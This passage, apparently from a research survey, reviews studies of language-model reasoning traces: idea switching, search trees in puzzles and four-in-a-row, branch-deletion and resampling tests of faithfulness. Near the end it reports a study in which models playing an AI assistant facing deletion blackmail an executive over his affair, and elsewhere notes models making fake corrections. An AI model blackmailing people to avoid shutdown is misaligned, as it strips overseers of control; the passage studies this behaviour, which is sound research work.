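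Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, used terms such as "alternatively" to identify changes of direction throughout the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of QwQ. Both models switched between ideas more often on harder problems, as one would expect if they were trying alternatives. They also switched more often in responses that ended in a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues use the term "underthinking" for the problem of a model dropping one idea for another before it has worked out where the first leads. Such a model searches more broadly but less deeply. Trees extracted from game play allow a more exact measurement of breadth and depth.

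*SmartSwitch* (2025) found a similar pattern, using a threshold of 100 tokens to identify ideas that models had dropped too soon. It also notes that models have to leave unproductive ideas, so switching is not a fault in itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that hypotheses and analogies came later in unsuccessful traces. On average, a hypothesis appeared 47% of the way through an unsuccessful trace, compared with 35% for a successful one.

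It is hard to tell from these correlations whether switching causes wrong answers, because a difficult problem makes a model more likely both to change direction and to fail. To show that a switch was premature, a researcher would need to establish that the abandoned idea could have worked, for example by making the model continue with it.

### Whether changes of strategy help

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried to control for difficulty when they looked for aha moments. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces from successive stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded board to free a particular car.

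The study defined a shift as a point where the model abandons its strategy for a qualitatively different one. A program first searched for cues such as "wait", so the method would miss a change of strategy that the model did not announce. GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had changed, and the system recorded no shift in doubtful cases.

An aha moment had to meet three further conditions:

1. At every earlier stage of training, the model had usually failed the problem.
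2. At those stages, it had rarely shifted strategy on that problem.
3. At the current stage, traces with a shift were right more often than traces overall.

The researchers varied the cut-offs for "usually" and "rarely", but aha moments remained very uncommon. Across all tasks and settings, their detector flagged 1.79% of samples. Shifts of any kind occurred in about 6.3% of traces and did not become more frequent with training. The figures for the smallest model, which supplied most of the traces, vary widely by task.

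| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all these traces, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one, but this gap mostly reflects how the shifts were spread across the tasks. About 83% of them occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

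The mathematics result is more informative. The raw difference was about 18 percentage points, and comparing attempts at the same problem reduced it to about 8. More than half of the apparent harm therefore came from shifts being more common on problems that were hard for the model. The remaining difference does not show that shifts cause errors, because even on the same problem a model may be more likely to change strategy in attempts that are going badly. The crossword result is too unstable to interpret, because a separate analysis of the same number of traces gives a difference in the opposite direction.

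It is also unclear how far these results apply to stronger reasoning models. The main model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and training raised its mathematics score only from 31% to 35%. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1's shift rate as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then tested whether shifts helped when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

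H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Even among the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest average entropy, those with a shift were less accurate, although the difference was no longer statistically clear.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. After an initial response, the researchers ran the model again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Mathematics accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over all traces, and the gain was larger where entropy had been high. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 correct answers with wrong ones. A fresh attempt without the cue would produce roughly equal numbers of each, so a second try alone does not explain the gain. The cue made little difference on crosswords,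 where the second pass corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 wrong.

These results fit those of Chen, Wu and colleagues. Models could correct some errors when a researcher told them to look again, but they seldom did so effectively on their own. A model that fails to correct itself may therefore be able to find a better answer but lack a reliable way of deciding when to reconsider.

### Turning a trace into a tree

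Counts of words, answers and shifts don't show how the parts of a trace relate. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recovers more of this structure by turning a trace into a tree of partial solutions. It separately records the order in which the model visited the nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking.

In the Game of 24 trace for 4, 9, 10 and 13, the tree has three end points if line 5 counts as a single dead end: the failed result of 16, that dead end, and 24. The first two are on branches that split at the start, so they are six steps apart along the tree. The second and third share the opening move 13 − 9, so they are only four steps apart. ReJump averages these two distances to get a jump distance of 5. A longer jump distance means that the model moves to very different solutions, and a shorter one means that it varies what it has just tried.

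Other measures include the share of attempts that succeed (one in three here) and the share made after the first correct attempt (zero). Another identifies traces in which the model reaches the same end point more than once, a sign that it has lost track of its search.

Traces that end in the same answer can look quite different by these measures. When Zeng and colleagues asked three models to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, all three found (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the solution, Grok 3 Mini Beta did the same but checked it, and DeepSeek-R1 tried and abandoned other combinations first. At least in this case, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained real alternatives before the first correct answer, and *First Try Matters* would not have counted them as reflection.

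Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models explored and verified more than ordinary language models prompted to write a chain of thought. Their advantage came from producing more varied solutions, though individual attempts were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning increased exploration on tasks that required it. Using the study's measures of exploration and verification to select traces or prompts also raised scores on the Game of 24 by 6.8% to 9.1%. Moving between alternatives can therefore be associated with success on a short puzzle, even though frequent switching is associated with failure in mathematics.

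Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, builds the trees by reading each trace and reconstructing its steps. Its trees closely matched human ones on the Game of 24, with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. On the more varied MATH-500 problems, people judged about 80% of its reconstructions correct. Many of the studies also rely on automatic labelling, and Kou and colleagues found that using a language model to judge how often traces contained revisions could reverse a trend found with human labels.

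### Systematic search and wandering

A trace can contain many branches and still be a poor search. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines systematic exploration by three conditions. Every move must obey the rules of the problem, the exploration must reach at least one solution, and every state visited must help to reach a solution or rule out a dead end. The second condition is debatable because it excludes a program that checks every option and correctly concludes that there is no solution.

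To make traces easier to check, Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with known procedures, including the Game of 24, and told models to write each step in a fixed format. They describe eight kinds of failure.

| Type | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Considers a state that the rules exclude, such as using a number twice |
| | Procedure omission | Stops early or skips part of the space |
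| | Incorrect backtracking | Returns to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Repeats something it has already tried |
| | Infinite self-loop | Cycles through the same steps without end |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Relies on information that an earlier step has made out of date |
| | Execution error | Gets a calculation or look-up wrong |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | Gives a result that contradicts its own trace |

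In one Game of 24 trace, a model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 at least three times and got 19 each time. In another, a model repeated the same cycle 90 times before it ran out of tokens. Its earlier failures were still in the text, but it did not use them to avoid repeating itself.

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to argue that such lapses matter more as problems get deeper. Suppose a solution lies at the end of d choices between two branches. The model usually explores both branches, but at each choice it may overlook one. If q is the probability that it does not, and m is the number of solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

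p = 1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ.

With q = 0.9 and a single solution, the chance of success is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, at depth 10 and 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, at depth 30. With ten solutions, it is about 99% at depth 10 but only 38% at depth 30. A careless search could therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark of shallow problems with several solutions.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that the model has an ample budget, that its chance of omitting a branch is constant, and that it never notices an omission later. It also treats the paths to different solutions as independent, although paths that share an early branch would be lost together. And it assumes that every omission loses the right path. If half of omissions dropped a branch that didn't matter, a 10% chance of an omission would leave a 95% chance of keeping the right path at each choice, and success at depth 10 would be about 63%. Skipping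 a branch is also not always a mistake, since a good search uses hints to avoid unpromising options. The formula is best read as an illustration of how small lapses compound, not as an estimate of how often models fail.

Lu and colleagues measured the decline by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. Coverage fell for all six as the number of orderings grew, and it fell fastest for the smaller models. The task demands a complete list, but most searches need only one good solution. Long lists also use up tokens, and the three smallest models had a limit of 32,768 per run.

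The most advanced models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both from 2025, so the results do not establish that 2026 models wander in the same way. There is a little evidence that newer models do better. When Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, which is newer than DeepSeek-R1, it monitored itself more effectively, and hypotheses had a weaker tendency to come late in failed traces. Researchers could repeat the ordering test on current closed models because it needs only the list a model produces, but a full audit of repeated states and faulty backtracking would require the raw trace.

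### Why counts do not establish influence

Counts can show how often traces name and evaluate alternatives, but not whether the evaluations affected the choice. For example, when a model checks a correct answer and keeps it (a confirmatory reflection), the counts are the same whether it would have changed the answer after a failed check or kept it regardless.

A model can also announce a correction without changing its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts that pointed out an error in the model's earlier reasoning. While the model was still working on its first solution, it corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, and in another 32.4% it edited the text but kept reasoning from the original mistake. During later solutions, it made such fake corrections in 64.2% of cases, refused in 31.1%, and corrected the error in fewer than 5%. Someone counting revisions in the text could easily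 have counted the fake ones too.

But some written reversals may reflect a real change. Kou and colleagues cite evidence that such reversals coincide with shifts in the model's internal belief, as measured by probes.

Kang and colleagues came closer to testing influence when they prepared their training data. They cut traces off at a candidate answer and had the model finish without further reflection, and it gave that same answer more than 99.5% of the time. However, they had selected traces that ended correctly and reached the right answer more than six times, where a change seems least likely. The result also doesn't show whether the alternatives the model considered before the first candidate had any influence.

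## What board games show about look-ahead in reasoning traces

In a board game, a researcher can work out which moves each method of choosing would produce, then compare them with the moves a language model played. This is one way to apply the third test, whether the choice depends on the evaluations. Chen and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row and concluded that language models write out look-ahead but choose their moves as if they had not written it.

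### Turning traces into search trees

Four-in-a-row is a larger relative of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on any free square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The board has only 45 lines of four, but van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), who used the game to study human planning, put the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶. That is too many for a language model to have memorised the best move in each.

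The 27 models in the tournament included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the results cover systems from 2024 and 2025, not the strongest current ones. On each turn, a model received the rules and the current position, and could write out its reasoning before giving a move. The 14 models with readable reasoning supplied 9,696 traces.

GPT-5 read each trace and built a tree of the moves considered in it. Depth 1 holds the playing model's possible moves, depth 2 the opponent's replies, and depth 3 the playing model's answers to those replies. Each level is one ply, a single move by one player.

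To check these trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, 10 from each model. The researchers measured agreement by

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree).

The average was 0.956. GPT-5 reproduced the whole tree exactly for 75% of the traces, and in the rest it typically got one node wrong. It missed about 3% of the moves at depth 1 and 16% at depth 4, but it also added roughly as many wrong moves as it missed, so the extraction did not make the traces look much shallower than they were.

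A simple program that searched for coordinates found 18.1 per trace, while the annotator marked only 6.3 as moves under consideration. Traces also name squares when they describe the pieces already on the board, so counting every square mentioned would greatly overstate how many moves the model considered.

### Many first moves, few replies

The trees were shallow, with a mean maximum depth of 1.78 plies, compared with estimates of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game. A typical trace did not go past the opponent's first reply.

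In the hand-transcribed traces, the annotator found 800 candidate first moves, 186 replies by the opponent and 164 moves at greater depth. The traces averaged 5.7 first moves but only 1.3 replies. Even if each reply followed a different first move, 614 of the first moves (77%) would have no reply, so the traces contain no simulated consequences for most of the options they name.

Language models that considered more first moves tended to win more games. How far ahead the models looked did not predict their win rate once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves. This fits the idea that a player who judges moves at a glance does better by considering more of them. But the link between first moves and wins is only a correlation across at most 14 models, and a stronger model may list more moves and play better for unrelated reasons.

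### Four models of how a move is chosen

To find out which parts of a tree were related to the move, Chen and colleagues compared four statistical models of choice. All four use a heuristic, which is a quick score for a position that requires no look-ahead. It has the general form

h(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …,

where each f measures some feature of position s, such as control of the centre or a partly completed line, and each w is the weight that the player gives it. Another parameter sets how much the player's own threats count relative to the opponent's. The features come from research on human players.

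The choice models differ in which positions they score:

- The no-tree model ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move.
- The myopic model scores the position after each first move named in the trace and ignores everything deeper.
- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works back to the first moves by the minimax rule. Where the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest score among the next positions. Where the player is to move, it takes the highest.
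- The discount model mixes the quick score with the score worked back from deeper positions.

In the discount model, the value of any position that has further moves below it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ B(s),

where B(s) is the lowest or highest value among the next positions, depending on who is to move. A position at the end of a branch simply gets h(s). Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic model, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree model. The fitted value of γ therefore measures how much weight the deeper positions carry.

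Players do not always pick the move with the highest value, so all four models turn values into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(move i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ).

The sum runs over the available first moves. Suppose a trace considers two first moves, A and B, and two replies to each. The positions have these scores from the player's point of view:

| First move | Score straight after it | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 |
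|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The myopic model values A at 2 and B at 1, and gives A a probability of 73%. The full-tree model assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. It gives B a probability of 88%. With γ = 0.5, the discount model values A at 0 and B at 0.5, and gives B a probability of 62%. B becomes more probable than A when γ exceeds one third.

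### The myopic model fits best

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each language model, choosing the values that made its actual moves most probable. They excluded Llama-3.3-70B because it had fewer than 20 usable turns, which left 13 models.

The myopic model fitted every language model better than the full-tree model did. The myopic model alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree model alone did so on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero throughout. The full-tree model also did worse for language models that searched more deeply, though one would expect it to do better if they were acting on that search. For human players, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

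The fitting method could have detected the opposite result. When the researchers simulated players who applied the full-tree rule to the same extracted trees, it correctly identified all 13. It also identified 12 of 13 simulated myopic players, missing only the one for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest turns, at 211.

Features designed for people might suit the myopic model, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 15 features that were more general, one for the centre and 14 that counted how many pieces each side had in every possible line of four. The myopic model again fitted all 13 language models better than the full-tree model did, and the fitted γ was zero for ten of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues describe these values as small, but 0.44 would be enough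 to change the preferred move from A to B in the example above. The evidence that the models completely disregard deeper positions is therefore less uniform than the main analysis suggests.

The models that used the tree also predicted moves better than the no-tree model. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that the trees carry information about the decision, but part of the advantage comes from the method. The extraction instructions counted a language model's final move as one of its candidates, and the researchers left out turns where the move played was missing from the tree. The tree-based models therefore chose from a short list that always contained the move played, while the no-tree model chose among all legal moves. A random list of the same length that also contained the move played would have been a fairer comparison.

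The advantage was largest for language models that considered few first moves. A short list would produce this result anyway, but Chen and colleagues also reasonably conclude that if a language model names only two moves out of thirty, it has done most of the selection before it starts to compare them. The trace contains little information about how the model excluded the other 28.

### What the better fit leaves open

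A myopic player can still recognise many threats, because the heuristic can detect them without simulating a move. For instance, it can give a low score to any position where the opponent has three pieces in an open line. A language model may reach the same judgement by writing in its trace that the opponent would then complete the line, which adds a position at depth 2. If both methods lead to the same choice, the extra position does not improve the prediction of that choice, even when the written look-ahead led the language model to reject the move.

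The lopsided trees also cause a problem for the full-tree model. Suppose the trace in the example had included replies to A but none to B. The full-tree model would then compare A after its worst reply, at −2, with B straight after the move, at 1. This is unfair to A, because a position usually looks better before the opponent has replied. If a language model examines replies mainly for the move it already favours, the full-tree model will penalise that move. A sensible player with such a lopsided tree might use the replies to check for disasters and otherwise trust its first impression.

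The simulations do not rule this out, since the simulated players followed either the full-tree or the myopic rule exactly. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned some rule other than minimax, such as responding to obvious threats. The fitting results are strong evidence against systematic minimax over the written tree, but weaker evidence that nothing below depth 1 has any influence.

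### Deleting branches from the trace

Chen and colleagues then tested influence more directly by deleting parts of traces from three reasoning models, among them Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. First, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph by its role, such as describing the board, analysing a candidate or announcing the final decision. It also recorded which first move each paragraph belonged to and the depth of every simulated move. On a sample of 150 paragraphs, its labels for final decisions all matched a person's, and it found 98.2% of the simulated moves.

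The researchers always removed the final decision from the trace so that the model could not just repeat it. They then removed a whole branch, meaning every paragraph about one first move and every comparison that mentioned it. They put the shortened trace back into the model's context, closed the reasoning and let the model write at most 64 more tokens, so it had to answer from what was left, with no room to reason again in writing.

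| Text removed, in addition to the final decision | Turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The branch for the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% in the three models |
| The largest branch for a rejected move | At most 1.2% |
| The branch for the chosen move, except its shallow paragraphs | 2.5% to 4.5% |

The 32.0% figure is for Qwen3-Next. "Shallow paragraphs" mention only the model's own first moves and don't simulate the opponent's reply, so the model could usually recover its choice without seeing any reply to it.

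In an earlier version of the study, which covered only Qwen3-Next, removing the final decision alone changed 2.1% of moves. When the researchers deleted the chosen branch and then restored its shallow paragraphs, 4.1% of moves still differed from the original. Restoring deeper paragraphs as well reduced this only to 3.7%.

These results establish that the trace affects the move, because removing the chosen branch made more difference than removing other branches. But the move could still be substantially independent of the trace. Qwen3-Next played the same move in 68% of turns even after losing the whole branch about it. It may have found the move again from the board, or the remaining text may still have pointed to it. The researchers left the opening description of the board in place, and a remark there that the opponent needs one more square to win would be enough to identify the right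 move.

### What a deletion can prove

Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper look-ahead has a negligible causal effect and that only the shallowest evaluation of each candidate drives the choice. Several other explanations fit the same numbers.

Deleting a branch removes both the name of a move and its evaluation. If a trace discussed five squares and one was deleted, the model might choose one of the other four simply because the text no longer mentions the fifth. Restoring the shallow paragraphs brings back the name along with any judgment they contain. Researchers could separate the effects of the name and the evaluation by restoring only a neutral sentence that names the move, or by restoring the original paragraph with its verdict reversed. If naming the move were enough to make the model choose it again, even the shallow evaluation would have little effect on the choice.

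The small effect of deleting a rejected branch is also hard to interpret, because we should expect almost no change whether the model compared its options perfectly or never compared them at all. A player who scores three moves at 5, 3 and 1 would pick the first even with no record of the second. A better test would be to insert a winning verdict for the rejected move, as with the false success in the Game of 24 trace, and see whether the model switches.

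The deletion experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread its look-ahead when it answers, but the look-ahead may still have affected the verdict when the model first wrote it. For example, the model might follow a move for four plies, find that it leads to a win and then write "so this square looks very strong". That sentence mentions only the first move, so it counts as shallow and stays in the edited trace. The model can then repeat its choice without the four-ply analysis, because the edited trace still contains the verdict.

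If verdicts based on deeper search regularly changed the choice, as this explanation implies, the full-tree model should have predicted the moves better, but it did worse. However, the lopsided trees make that comparison less reliable, so neither experiment fully makes up for the other's weaknesses. Another experiment could do so by changing what happens at depth 3 or 4 in an unfinished trace, before any verdict appears, and letting the model continue in its own words.

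The researchers also discarded any edit that would have removed more than 85% of a trace, to avoid leaving the model with almost nothing. This precaution was reasonable, but it excluded turns in which nearly all the reasoning concerned a single move, and those turns may differ from the rest.

### Why a model might ignore its own look-ahead

Chen and colleagues offer three compatible explanations for the pattern. Transformers may be bad at working values back through a tree when the relevant positions are scattered across a long text. They may also have learned a different rule for judging moves. Finally, ignoring deep look-ahead may be sensible, because the positions a model imagines become less reliable the further ahead it looks.

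The earlier example illustrates the third explanation. The full-tree model rejects A because reply 1 leads to a score of −2. Suppose the language model has misread the board, and the square for reply 1 is already occupied. The opponent's only remaining reply to A leads to a score of 1, while B is still worth 0, so A is the better move. The myopic rule picks A, but the full-tree rule still rejects it because it counts the impossible reply. Minimax is especially vulnerable to this error because it judges each move by the reply that leads to the lowest score, so one imagined reply can make it reject a good move.

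Errors accumulate along a line of play, as they do over a long chain of tokens. On this view, a model relies on shallow judgments because it has learned to discount distant predictions, and it might search more deeply once its predictions became more accurate.

The practical advice depends on which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues suggest training signals that reward models for using deep look-ahead as well as for the outcome. That could help if models have good information and fail to act on it. If the information is bad, training a model to act on it would make its play worse, and the first thing to improve would be its ability to keep track of the board. The study doesn't report how often the imagined positions were correct, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

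### Good moves after wrong descriptions

Some examples from tic-tac-toe show how far a written account of the board can drift from the real one. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on the game. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can find every optimal move. Their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose an optimal move for about 76% of test positions after training, up from 8% before.

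In one trace, X had three squares to choose from, and only the centre would win, by completing the middle row. The model played the centre, but the reason given in the trace was wrong, because it relied on a diagonal where O already had a piece.

Nagar and Tan give two further examples of optimal moves after false descriptions, but these are weaker evidence. In one, the model was playing O and wrote that it would take a square on the right, make X block in the centre, and then force a win. But X already occupied the centre and was threatening to win on both of the free squares, so O would lose whichever one it took. The move counted as optimal only because the alternative was just as bad.

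In the other example, the trace gave the number of free squares as one, when there were six. O could hold a draw by playing any of the four corners, so a random legal move would have been optimal two-thirds of the time. Random moves are often optimal in such a small game, which is a problem for using optimal moves as evidence. For positions with at most two legal moves, Nagar and Tan calculate that random play is optimal 76.0% of the time, and their model scored only 83.1%.

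Misreading the board also accompanied bad moves. In a fourth trace, the model declared the board full although four squares were free, then played a corner instead of blocking X's winning line. The paper presents selected examples and does not report how often the model's moves failed to match its descriptions of the board. The first trace shows that a correct move can follow an incorrect reason, but with three squares available, the model might have guessed.

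Other measurements in the same study give firmer evidence that these models were not searching reliably. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board does not change the best play, so a player who searched properly would choose the corresponding square each time. Nagar and Tan tested this on pairs of matching boards that each had a single optimal move. The trained model chose corresponding squares in only about 60% of the pairs, whether or not it had seen those positions in training.

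Nagar and Tan also used probes, which are small classifiers, to test what information could be read from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. Even before reinforcement learning, the probes could perfectly identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. The strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block or could force a win, was only weakly readable. The probe for this scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reinforcement learning did not raise the score. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning taught the model to make more use of information already explicit in the prompt, without building strategic concepts.

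That conclusion covers only what was present before the trace began, and they acknowledge that the probes would miss anything the model computed while writing. In their last experiment, they took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, and copied the activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model give the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The model therefore combines the board information that determines its move late in the network, as it produces its answer, whatever reason it has given in the text.

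## Resampling and editing the trace to see what changes the decision

Chen and colleagues tested altered versions of a single path by deleting branches from four-in-a-row traces. But a language model samples its text, so the same prompt can lead to different traces and different actions. To find out whether a sentence influenced an action, a researcher needs to know how often each action follows with and without the sentence. Resampling, or restarting the model many times from one point in its trace, estimates both frequencies.

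### One trace and many continuations

Suppose an AI agent finds an error in an invoice and can either email the client or ask its manager. Its trace includes the sentence "The client should hear about this today", and it sends the email. A researcher restarts the model 100 times from just after that sentence, and 80 runs end in an email. The researcher then restarts it 100 times from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something else there, and 50 runs end in an email. The sentence raised the share of emails by about 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The original trace would look the same if both shares had been 80% and the sentence had made no difference.

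When there are more than two possible outcomes, researchers usually compare the two sets of shares using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

Here p(a) is the share of runs ending in action a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. The result is 0 when the shares are identical. In the invoice example it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

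A sentence can predict an outcome while barely affecting it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence's measured effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the answer. The wording of a step is also a poor guide to its importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that consequential steps are relatively rare. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements.

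### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Earlier tests took less computation because they changed the trace and looked only at the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short and asked for an immediate answer, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the reasoning or replaced it with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a later version of the filler test, which replaces the whole trace with three dots and scores the original trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

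As with the deletions in four-in-a-row, an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have worked the answer out again or corrected the inserted mistake.

Cutting a trace short can also hide the importance of a step. If a sentence starts a long calculation, an answer forced right after it will be no better than one forced right before it, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. Forced answers are more useful for finding when the model's answer stops changing, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses them for this.

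### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, where choosing a different but plausible token would lead to a very different outcome. They started with one response from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from before reasoning models. At each position they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the outcomes by the probability of the token that led to them:

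outcomes at position t = Σ p(w) × (outcomes when token w comes at position t).

This required about a million tokens per response, so the researchers used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in the outcomes in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of four names, 27% on grade-school mathematics, and 0% on a simple coin-flip puzzle.

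One question required GPT-3.5 to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token of the response. At that token, the model wrote "Mia", and its answer became almost certain to be Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Writing "Robin" instead would have led to a completely different set of outcomes.

On a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9 m/s², but then stated the result as 9.8 m/s². For the first digit of the result, it gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%.

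Some forks occurred in places that seem unimportant, such as an opening bracket. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks may mean a model decides the outcome as it writes rather than planning it beforehand. They note that a person telling a story who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, while a language model might. GPT-3.5 wasn't trained in long reasoning, though, and a model that has learned to backtrack might recover from an unlucky token more often.

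### Alternatives across runs and within a run

Resampling measures what a model could have written in other runs. It doesn't show whether the model considered several options within a single run. GPT-3.5 could have named either actress, but the response named only Mia Sara and didn't compare the two. The switch came from sampling a token, with no sign that the model had evaluated both candidates.

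Conversely, a trace might compare five options carefully and reach the same choice in all 100 continuations from every point. Resampling would then show no sentence to be important, even if the comparison identified the best option. Varied outcomes show that the action was still open in one sense, which is relevant to the fourth test, but they don't show that the model's evaluations determined it.

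Researchers could test the effect of an evaluation more directly by keeping the options fixed, varying only the evaluation, and resampling the rest of the trace. In the invoice example, the model might sometimes write that the manager can deal with the error quickly and sometimes that the manager is too busy. A researcher could insert each evaluation at the same point and run 100 continuations from each. If the shares of the two actions differed between the two sets of continuations, the choice would depend on the evaluation.

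### Sentences that redirect a solution

Sentences are easier to interpret than tokens and still short enough to test one at a time. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled 100 continuations at every sentence in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

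A model that restarts just before a sentence often writes nearly the same sentence again, so the new continuation provides little evidence of what would happen without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, judged by the similarity of vectors representing the two sentences. They measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in those continuations and in continuations that keep the original sentence.

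In a comparison of resampling with forcing an answer after each sentence, calculations changed the forced answers most, but resampling showed that the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including by backtracking. A likely reason is that once the model has chosen a plan, it will carry out the calculation in most continuations anyway.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point still produced wrong answers, so that method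 would not have revealed the change.

The model found that the number is 419,430 in decimal and needs 19 bits. It noticed that this conflicted with its earlier answer of 20, checked its arithmetic and eventually explained the missing bit. To see how the sentences in this reasoning were connected, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on the probabilities of later tokens. Blocking the sentence in which the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 strongly affected two later sentences, the one where it noticed the conflict and the one where it resolved it. This is some evidence that the model used both answers rather than just writing them one after the other. However, it doesn't show that the model would have returned to 20 if the check had supported it.

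Blocking attention also puts a model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and the results agreed only modestly with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20 across traces. Resampling needs answers that vary, so the study covers problems that the model sometimes gets wrong and leaves out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agree. The importance of backtracking in this study is therefore compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that models rarely change an answer once they have reached it.

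### The reasons a model gives for blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a decision with no correct numerical answer. They adapted a fictional scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe it in seven minutes and that Johnson is having an affair. Alex can send emails, so it could blackmail Johnson. The prompt includes an instruction to consider how the situation affects the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals.

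The study used four open-weight reasoning models, two from Qwen and one each from DeepSeek and Nvidia. For each model, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations at every sentence. Another language model classified the resulting actions as explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal or acceptance. It also labelled each sentence in the traces by its function. The main categories were:

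| Type of sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Works out the facts, such as who can stop the wipe |
| Leverage identification | Picks out something to exploit, such as the affair |
| Urgency and time | Mentions the deadline |
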